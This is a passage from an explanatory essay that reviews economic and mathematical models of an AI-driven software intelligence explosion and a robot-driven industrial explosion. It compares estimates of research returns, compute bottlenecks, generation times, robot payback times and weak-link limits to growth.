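Each doubling of the total research effort produces *r* doublings of software quality, so researchers can estimate *r* from past growth in both. If efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles, *r* is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. If the number of researchers also triples, *r* is 1. Both cases fit figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect. In one estimate, efficiency in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, grows threefold a year, and staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold. But in another estimate, efficiency across the whole development process grows tenfold a year, which would put *r* between 2.1 and 3.3.

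*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, gives more careful estimates for three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate was 1.89 for language models (90% credible interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). The interval for the third subfield was wider still, and only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. A 2024 study of computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found 0.83, according to a comparison in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Ho and Whitfill think the data behind the debate are unreliable, as their title suggests.

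In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) nonetheless worked out what these estimates would imply if AI took over all of the research. Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With a difference of 0.39, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

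The average value of λ, 1.40, is odd because λ is at most 1 in Jones's equation, where it represents people getting in each other's way. A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Keeping the same *r* but setting λ to 1 lowers β to about 0.72, and the tenfold acceleration then takes 23 months. The result also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a system to the standard of GPT-2, an early language model, about 700-fold, which means training efficiency doubled every nine months. With λ set to 1 and a first doubling of nine months, the tenfold acceleration would take almost four years. This would still be a very quick transition, but it would give people much more time to react than a year and a half.

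The calculation also assumes that *r* stays constant, that nothing else slows research, and that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to *A*. The last assumption is fairly natural if *A* measures the efficiency of running AI. But the estimates of *r* use training efficiency, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a better-trained system is equivalent to.

Chan and colleagues describe errors that could make the estimates of *r* too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover, and some apparent software progress may have depended on that growth, which would make the estimates too high. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high computing power but relatively small ones at low. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low.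 Ho and Whitfill also had to use the number of people publishing papers in a field as a stand-in for research labour.

### More researchers or better ones

In the standard model, enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model divides research into tasks and separates progress in capability, which is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much of that work a given stock of chips can do.

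An acceleration requires AI both to learn more tasks and to need less computing power to run. If AI can't learn the remaining tasks, the people who do them limit the overall pace. If it learns more tasks but needs just as much computing power, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more work, and its automated workforce doesn't grow. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both returns must exceed 1 for an acceleration to occur.

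The return for efficiency, which is *r* applied mainly to the cost of running AI, is 1.07. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than research staff, which has grown about 2.4-fold. The return for capability is 3.45, which Tadepalli derives from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. On his assumptions, every time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that still needed people.

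Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew his inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges meant to span the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. His more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, so the answer depends mostly on how quickly AI becomes more efficient to run. But the efficiency estimates in his sources vary widely. One is a 3.2-fold gain in a single year, and another is only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, counting only improvements that work equally well at any scale.

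### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips researchers need to test their ideas. This omission could be serious, because even millions of automated researchers would have to share the laboratory's chips. If thought and experiments are substitutes, more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing and choosing experiments better, but if they are complements, extra researchers eventually contribute almost nothing without more chips.

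Economists often combine computing power *K* and labour *L* with a formula such as (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ). When ρ is negative, the two are complements, and as labour grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero and research effort approaches a ceiling. If *K* and *L* both start at 1, the ceiling is 32 times the starting level for ρ = −0.2, 4 times for ρ = −0.5 and twice for ρ = −1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a ceiling of about 30 times for ρ = −0.2 with unlimited superintelligent researchers. While it lasted, research at 30 times the present pace would produce a decade's progress every four months. A shortage of chips could therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow a very fast transition.

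Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power. They examined how much OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek increased computing power per employee as chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. They summarise this response as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Their first estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour and computing power are strong substitutes.

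They then counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. The cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips were getting cheaper, because the largest models had grown so quickly. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

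If the first estimate is right, *r* above 1 is enough for an explosion. If the second is right, an explosion also requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did become easier to find, a fixed staff of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Their data can't show which estimate is right. They had 27 yearly observations from four companies and no direct figures for research computing power. They assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a very different estimate, in which final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio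 had stayed constant, but if it changed a lot over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

The crux is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Better software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, but this gain cancels out if companies use the same software to train larger models and then need larger experiments. A laboratory that learned to rely on tests a thousandth of full size could run a thousand times as many. That gain would come only once, so its researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones perform. Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed, which seems right because two reasonable versions of one study support opposite conclusions.

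### Data and uneven progress

A shortage of data could also limit progress. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the internet will probably supply new data too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers already partly avoid this problem by having a model make many attempts and training it on whether they succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI agent can change some code, run it and check the result. In biology, the checks are slower and more expensive.

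AI could therefore become very good at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while the economy hardly changed.

Progress within AI research could be uneven too. If the code that runs a calculation on a chip already achieves half the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most make it twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of the work more than others, producing "growth spurts" that may stall when the other parts become the bottleneck. A short acceleration would therefore be weak evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

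### Linked research and the strength of present feedback

AI could also speed up research on chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study research fields that speed up one another's progress. Chan and colleagues report the paper's finding that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks were hard to automate.

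Two fields that improve each other can accelerate even if neither could sustain an acceleration alone. Suppose that 1% better software raises the pace of software progress by 0.7% and that of hardware progress by 0.4%, while 1% better hardware raises the pace of hardware progress by 0.7% and that of software progress by 0.4%. An acceleration requires each 1% improvement to raise the pace by more than 1%, so 0.7% is too little for either field alone. But if both improve by 1%, the pace in each rises by 1.1%, and both accelerate. With more fields, the condition for acceleration is that the largest eigenvalue of the table of such percentages exceeds 1.

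Better AI can also earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues say this is self-evidently already happening inside AI companies. Linked research and higher earnings make an acceleration more likely than models of software alone suggest. The acceleration would probably be slower, though, because the extra feedback has to pass through factories and data centres.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the feedback is now. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual figure has been around 9% since companies launched coding agents, AI systems that write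 and run code themselves.

On these figures, the feedback has about 60% of the strength it would need to sustain itself. Each improvement from people and chips would therefore lead to a limited series of further ones. In a model with constant feedback, AI would eventually progress 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as it would without helping in its own research.

The 9% is a rough estimate, and it has been rising. In a note published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The paper is reasonable evidence that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but it gives little idea of when that might change.

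### Generation time

Training takes time as well as chips, and the largest runs can last three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software quality would double about every two weeks once progress was ten times as fast as today. A three-month run would span six or seven doublings, or roughly a hundredfold improvement. To keep up that pace, developers would have to make each new model vastly better than the last or shorten each round of improvement. They could keep improving one model after its main training, or make training more efficient, but it is unclear how far either could go.

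The standard equation leaves out this problem because it assumes that every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. Ord instead divides progress into rounds, each with a generation time, the time from one AI system to its improved successor. He proves that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and the gains from all the rounds add up without limit. The first condition requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

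In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI does the research that doubles computing speed, and each doubling makes the AI work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the next four take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Continued forever, this series adds up to 48 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit within that time.

Now suppose that no round can take less than 3 months. The rounds take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3. Only five rounds are over by month 48, so if each doubles the system's ability, it is then 32 times as capable as at the start. After that, its ability grows 16-fold a year, reaching 512 times the starting level by the end of year five and about 540 million times by the end of year ten. This growth is very fast, but ability is finite on every date, and it would be even if every round multiplied it by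 a million.

Shrinking generation times are not always enough for ability to become infinite. If round *n* takes 24/*n* months, the rounds last 24, 12, 8, 6 and 4.8 months and keep getting shorter, but their total length still grows without limit, so ability never becomes infinite. If generation times shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/*n*^1.01, even a small and diminishing gain in each round can be enough.

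Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way of making chips can take decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same. He finds it plausible that growth in an intelligence explosion would accelerate while AI shortened generation times, continue at a high but constant rate once it could shorten them no further, and then level off.

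This makes an explosion hard to recognise from measurements. A system whose ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after would seem to be heading for infinity, but if growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month, its ability would still be finite on every date. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards infinity without strong assumptions about what follows. Some measures can also reach infinity harmlessly. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on one kind of task, although it may still be bad at others.

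Ord's theorem is a good reason to reject the vertical line at the end of many graphs of AI progress, but it is much less reassuring about how fast progress could be. Ord points out that research going ten times faster would produce a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous even if growth never accelerated again.

### Speed, jumps and rivals

These models make a very fast transition possible, but they don't make it likely. If AI takes over all of the research, *r* stays well above 1 and experiments don't run short of chips, progress could become ten times faster within a few years. The published estimates also allow labour and experiments to be strong complements, in which case the speed-up could be as small as twofold.

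The models are much less informative about whether there would be a jump. In Jones's equation, *A* passes through every value between its starting point and its later level, however large *r* is, so the equation can't produce a jump, just as it can't produce the unexpected discovery that Yudkowsky has in mind. Ord's rounds do produce steps, but he assumes the size of each step.

The switch to automated research could itself cause a jump, before the feedback has had time to work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power can produce about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. AI systems use roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. If expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's systems, that is enough for 20 million automated researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error. Leading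 companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

Going from 2,000 researchers to 2 million multiplies the pace of progress by 1,000^λ, which is about 32 if λ is 0.5 and 1,000 if λ is 1. The 17-month calculation leaves out this increase because it starts from today's pace. Numbers this large are hard to believe, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few percent a year. More importantly, the equation doesn't determine whether the extra researchers would arrive in one month or over ten years. That depends on how gradually AI learns the tasks involved in research, which the calculation takes as given.

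The models also give little information about whether there would be a single winner, because they usually represent one laboratory or the whole field with a single value of *A*. Ord does expect faster progress to make a single winner more likely, because a lead of a few months would be a bigger advantage. Suppose a rival follows the path that Chan and colleagues calculated, but exactly three months behind the leader. The leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the rival's at today's pace, and 14 times as good after 17 months of acceleration. But the equations have no term for copying or theft, which could end the lead much sooner.

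## Economic models of robots that build robots

The models above mostly hold the stock of chips fixed and estimate the effect of better software. Physical production has its own feedback loop. Robots can work in factories that make robots, and if they can also build the factories, their numbers could grow without depending on human labor. Some writers on AI call the resulting rapid growth in physical production an industrial explosion. It would begin as incremental automation but could still transform the physical world within a few years.

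### Workers as a manufactured good

A workshop with ten sewing machines and ten machinists gains little from an eleventh machine, and whole economies face the same limit. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a standard formula for output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

Here *L* is the number of workers, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and *A* is the level of technology. Increasing capital tenfold with the same workforce only doubles output, because 10^0.3 is about 2. Doubling both capital and the workforce also doubles output. Companies can buy more machines whenever they have the money, but they can't increase the number of adults available to work, so growth in rich countries depends heavily on better technology.

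If AI can do the workers' jobs, labor (*L*) becomes something that factories can produce. One group of robots makes motors and steel frames, a second assembles them into new robots, and the new robots build and staff the next plant. Output can then double repeatedly without any new inventions.

With unchanged technology, this growth would be fast but steady. It would accelerate if the larger economy also did more research. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, acceleration requires λ/φ + β to exceed 1. The ratio λ/φ measures the returns to research effort, as in the software models, but for technology across the whole economy. The exponent β measures how much output rises when every physical input rises. Published estimates imply that λ/φ is about 0.32, far too low for research alone to sustain acceleration. But if twice as many mines, factories and robots produce twice as much, β is 1 and the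 total is 1.32.

Davidson and MacAskill argue in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to agree is that software needs returns above 1 from research alone, whereas in physical industry copying factories already provides returns of 1, so research only has to add to that.

### Three stages

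Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. A fitter, for example, wears a phone whose camera and microphone let the AI follow the job and advise on the next step. The AI also reorganises whole factories using what it learns from thousands of such workers. This stage needs no new robots, so it could spread fairly quickly if people accepted it.

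Forethought estimates that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. AI guidance might double the average worker's productivity, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better management might triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI might double the manual workforce. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

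The three factors probably overlap. Top firms presumably owe part of their lead to better staff and newer machines, which AI advice can't supply quickly. By the formula above, doubling the labour without adding machines also raises output only 1.6-fold. But even a fivefold gain over ten years, rather than a tenfold one, would mean growth of 17% a year before robots had replaced anybody.

In the second stage, robots and other machines gradually take over physical work until a network of factories can reproduce itself. No single robot would need to copy itself, and many of the machines wouldn't look human. The third stage is nanotechnology. Small things such as bacteria can reproduce faster than large ones, so building ever smaller machines would be an advantage.

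Forethought expects all this to begin after an intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, has much better documentation to learn from, and avoids the complications of handling real objects. AI chips double in computing power per dollar about every two years and algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years per doubling. A company can also run millions of copies of a powerful AI system soon after training it, but would need years to make millions of robots, even if it already had a perfect one.

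These reasons support the order of events better than the length of the gap between them. If AI learned to control robots while it was still a mediocre researcher, the physical loop could start first.

### Payback times and doubling times

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculates how quickly a robot could pay for itself. A $30,000 robot that replaces work costing $30 an hour would do so in 1,000 hours, or just under six weeks if it runs nonstop.

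The calculation leaves out the computing power that controls the robot, as well as electricity, repairs, installation, interest and idle time. It also assumes the robot works as fast and as well as a person. The first row below is Binder's case, and the others change his assumptions one at a time. The changed figures are invented, except for the $100,000 price, which comes from Forethought.

| Robot | Saving per hour | Hours to repay | Weeks to repay |
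|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000, human pace, never stops | $30 | 1,000 | 6 |
| Same, at half the pace | $15 | 2,000 | 12 |
| Same, with running costs of $5 an hour | $10 | 3,000 | 18 |
| Same, at a price of $100,000 | $10 | 10,000 | 60 |
| Same, working 80 hours a week | $10 | 10,000 | 125 |

Even the last robot repays its price in about two and a half years, so the general conclusion holds even if conditions are much worse than assumed. Competition among robots is a bigger problem, because it would lower the price of the work. If an hour of human-pace work fell to $10, a half-pace robot would earn $5 an hour, all of which would go to running costs.

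A payback time also differs from a doubling time. A robot that has earned $30,000 has paid for a second one, but a factory still needs spare capacity to build it. Forethought starts from a similar calculation and then tries to correct for this. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, repaying its $100,000 price in five months.

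That price covers only a small share of the factory's cost, because the factory will make robots for perhaps ten years. To double the number of robots in one year, builders would need to build the whole extra factory in that year, at roughly ten times the annual cost. New factories also take one to two years to build. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, though cheap AI engineers might shorten it to about a year.

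The note's other method compares what manufacturers produce with the capital they use. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital. Forethought gives both figures in billions, which must be a mistake, because Erdil and Besiroglu put the whole US capital stock at $70 trillion. The ratio is the same either way. Manufacturing would need about 2.1 years to add as much value as its capital is worth, or a little under a year and a half if each new machine were put to use immediately.

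This is generous in one way, because human labour makes up about half the cost of making capital goods, and the robots that replaced it would cost something too. Forethought thinks that running factories day and night would more than offset this, and that AI management could cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. It estimates about a year for the first doubling. An appendix to the same note gives "a few years", so the estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of two or three. For comparison, the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong, but the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years.

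Later doublings could be quicker, because industries usually cut costs as they produce more. Forethought estimates from the records of other industries that robots would have to double in number between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three last a year each. The next three then last six months each, and the three after that last three months each, so the number of robots grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years. If no factory could reproduce in less than six months, growth over the same period would be about 180-fold.

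The note also considers doubling times of days or weeks, since fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. It extends the cost trend over a billionfold increase in robots, up to a limit set by sunlight. Depending on how fast costs fall, the final doubling time is a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last result is absurd and shows that trends from solar panels or chemicals are weak evidence when extended that far. The estimate for the first doubling is much better supported.

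The AI controlling the robots also has to be cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output could grow by more than 30% a year if the hardware and electricity to do one worker's job cost no more than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that the economy reinvests. They estimate a cost of about $15,000, excluding the robots' bodies, from the price of chips in 2023 and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, the economy would need to reinvest 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to reinvest everything. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, and if that continued, the cost would fall tenfold in just over eight years.

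### Binder's input-output analysis

Binder bases his growth estimate on input-output tables, which are official records of what industries buy from one another. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of table in the 1930s. An entry for aluminium smelting might show the electricity, ore and machining that a given amount of aluminium requires. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry uses. The latest detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017.

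Binder adds robots and computer chips to replace the workers. He then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which every industry could expand together. A common way to write the condition is

*x* = *Ax* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the output of each industry, *A* the goods that industries use up per unit of output, *B* the equipment and buildings they need per unit of output, and *g* the growth rate. Whatever the industries don't use up becomes new equipment. For example, suppose that $100 of equipment produces $150 of goods a year, and that materials, energy and repairs take $80 of this. The remaining $70 can buy more equipment, so the economy grows by 70% a year. If people consume half of the $70, it grows by 35%.

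Using the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Robots and chips make up such a small part of the total that a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly matter. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, but switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time only to closer to two years.

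Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without people to work in them. Binder assumes no new technology, no superintelligence, and production methods that engineers designed around human workers, so better methods would make growth faster than Binder's figure.

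The tables are good evidence that materials and machinery would allow very fast growth, but they contain no evidence that robots can do the work. An input-output table shows how much steel a shipyard buys, but not whether a robot can find a bad weld inside the hull. Binder assumes that AI can do the cognitive work humans do, and argues that such an AI could also control machines. He points out that operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, so clumsy mechanical hands can do skilled work when something intelligent controls them.

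Yearly doubling would take time to begin. Using a simpler 71-sector model of the build-out that assumes AGI arrives today, Binder finds that overall production would take several years to double. The first automated factories would compete with the rest of the economy for machine tools and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise, and more people might take factory jobs during the boom. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

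This sequence looks like a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, which requires world output to complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling starts. The comparison is imperfect because the test uses the value of output, and Binder refuses to convert his figures into GDP. He argues that prices would collapse if machines produced everything.

### Weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach a much slower forecast by asking how long it takes to automate everything. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), output depends on a long list of essential tasks, just as a carmaker that needs 100 parts can't build a car with only 99 of them. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from research, where a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

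The strength of these weak links depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. When σ is near zero, the economy needs tasks in nearly fixed proportions, and when it is 1 or above, no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They base this on studies of how easily machines replace workers, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and on the income that computers earn for their owners. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but its share of income in US private business has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0%, as one would expect if cheap computing soon runs into other limits.

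With σ at 0.3, unlimited free output in some tasks has little effect on total output. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy, total output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2% of US output, so infinite software would raise the total by less than 1%. Work that people could do remotely at a computer accounts for perhaps a third. Doing all of it infinitely well would raise total output by just under a fifth, or by half if σ is 0.5. On this model, even a superintelligence would leave the economy looking fairly normal if it never improved physical work.

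Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth under two rates of machine improvement. If machines throughout the economy keep improving at the rate typical of US private business since 1950, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. If every machine improves as quickly as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

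The slow version is close to a tipping point. Growth can eventually explode if the feedback between automation and new ideas, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ, exceeds 1. They approximate it as

Φ ≈ (0.5% + *x*/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At 1.7% a year, Φ is almost exactly 1, and at the computer industry's 4% it is about 2. Changing σ from 0.3 to 0.5 while keeping the other figures the same raises the slow version to 1.3. Halving *x* lowers it to about 0.6.

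The value of *x* is uncertain too. To measure it, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and when machines took them over. They call this measurement "heroic". Halving *x* cuts their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The paper is labeled preliminary, and its forecasts have changed between drafts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites growth of 13% by 2040 in the fastest case, compared with 9.6% in the March draft. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

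### One task in twenty

Suppose machines can do 19 out of 20 tasks in unlimited amounts, and people must still do the last one. Jones and Tonetti argue that output would still be finite, and that growth would eventually slow to 0.5% a year, their figure for how fast people get better at the remaining task. Binder is more optimistic, because people who used to do the other 19 tasks could move to the twentieth, and production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

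Both use the same arithmetic. If the tasks are equally important and workers stay where they are, output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)). If the freed workers can all do the remaining task, it rises by 20 times as much again:

| σ | Workers stay in their old tasks | Workers move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | No gain | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 1/3 | 4.5-fold | 89-fold |
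| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Binder's 20-fold figure is the one at the top right, which assumes that the weak links are as severe as possible but that workers move freely. Jones and Tonetti's long-run formula also gives 20-fold if σ is 0.5 and no workers move. Erdil and Besiroglu give the 89-fold figure, which they consider pessimistic.

Real workers would fall somewhere between the columns. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that might stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A redundant lorry driver could learn either job, but retraining would take more than a week.

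None of these figures shows how fast output would grow. A 20-fold rise over ten years means explosive growth of 35% a year, but over a century it means an unremarkable 3% a year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) similarly contrasts the weak-links papers with Davidson and colleagues' model of linked research fields, in which fast enough automation overcomes the bottlenecks.

Jones and Tonetti also measure GDP, while Binder measures the number of robots. Care for a dementia patient is part of GDP, so a shortage of carers limits GDP growth, but it doesn't limit the number of robots because no robot factory needs a carer. The rewiring job does limit the number of robots, since every new factory needs wiring. The weak links that matter for the industrial explosion are those in construction, mining, energy and manufacturing, so Jones and Tonetti's figures for the whole economy probably overstate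 how much weak links would slow it. Binder still can't dismiss weak links, however. If robots could do everything in a chip factory except repair one kind of machine, the number of repairers would limit chip production until somebody automated the repairs.

### Other obstacles

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine reasons why AI able to do most human work might still fail to cause explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, or a doubling in about 2.6 years. They gave each a rough chance of being decisive:

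| Obstacle | Chance of blocking explosive growth | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% | Countries that refused would fall behind in wealth and arms |
| Scarce land, energy or other inputs | 10–33% | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold |
| Slow automation | 10–33% | It should take 30 to 40 years at most |
| AI that firms can't rely on | 10–33% | It would have to leave people a large share of tasks |
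| Growth missing from the statistics | 10–33% | Agencies would adapt |
| Research harder than expected | 1–10% | More AI workers raise output without new ideas |
| Preference for human services | 1–10% | It would have to cover much of the economy |
| No such effect from past inventions | 1–10% | None could replace workers in general |
| Physical limits | 1–10% | They are still very far away |

If each of the first five obstacles has a 20% chance of preventing explosive growth, each of the last four has a 5% chance, and all nine are independent, the chance that none of them prevents it is only 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless consider explosive growth about as likely as not if AGI is developed this century, because they think the obstacles are linked. AI capable of getting round one bottleneck would probably get round others. This is plausible for shortages and hard research problems,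 but less so for regulation, since more capable AI might frighten governments into stricter rules.

Their historical case against regulation is England's attempt to keep its industrial machinery secret. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took both abroad. This shows how hard it is to stop a valuable technology from spreading. It is weaker evidence about whether a country will approve thousands of new mines, power lines and factories at the speed the models require, since a grid connection can be delayed without a world agreement. Binder replies that construction would move to another state or country, and that at least one would approve it. His argument is convincing against a permanent halt but does not rule out a delay of years.

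The speed of investment is another concern. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and at times reached 15%. Explosive growth would need 30% a year, with AI helping to plan and manage the construction. That is far faster than any large economy has grown, though nothing in the models rules it out.

### How gradual automation could turn fast

Weak links also push most of the gains from automation towards the end. Suppose that σ is 1/3, that freed workers can move, and that machines take over one percentage point of all tasks every year and then do them in unlimited amounts. Each time the share of tasks still needing people halves, output rises 2.8-fold:

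| Share of tasks still needing people | Years taken | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 25% | 25 | 4% |
| From 10% to 5% | 5 | 23% |
| From 2% to 1% | 1 | 183% |

Growth rises from the rate of a healthy economy to a rate nobody has ever seen, even though automation advances at the same pace throughout and no invention arrives suddenly. The last row is unrealistic because machines can't supply unlimited output until other machines have built them. If Binder is right that a fully automated economy would double in about a year, growth could reach roughly 100% a year with existing methods.

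Gradual robot automation could therefore become fast, but only once machines can do nearly all the work of making more machines. Binder shows that the supply of materials and equipment would probably not prevent this speedup. Jones and Tonetti give good reasons to think that reaching that point could take decades if machines take over physical tasks at anything like the historical rate. Most of the difference between their forecasts comes from how quickly AI will learn the last few tasks, which neither model can determine.

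If it did happen, the acceleration would be continuous. For several years before the economy first doubled in a year, machine tool prices would rise and new power stations and factories would go up, and satellites could photograph most of this buildup. A lead would also grow more slowly than in software. A country two years ahead in an economy that doubles every year has four times its rival's production, as Binder calculates, whereas a company three months ahead in an accelerating software race could have software many times as good. A fourfold lead could still be enough for military dominance. Davidson and MacAskill argue that even twice a rival's GDP could provide it, by giving a country a 30-year technological advantage.

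## Robots and logistics software at work today

The economic models above can't determine how quickly machines will learn the physical work that people still do. Warehouses and freight are a good place to look for evidence because companies have been automating them for decades and a warehouse is much tidier than a building site. Much of this automation is software used to plan where goods go before any machine moves them.

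### How a logistics system decides what to do

A logistics system has to forecast how much of each product customers will buy, decide how much to stock in each warehouse, and plan the loads and routes to get it there. A mistake in an early step causes problems in later ones. For example, if the forecast for umbrellas in Leeds is too low, the warehouse there runs out, and a half-empty lorry has to make an emergency trip from Bristol.

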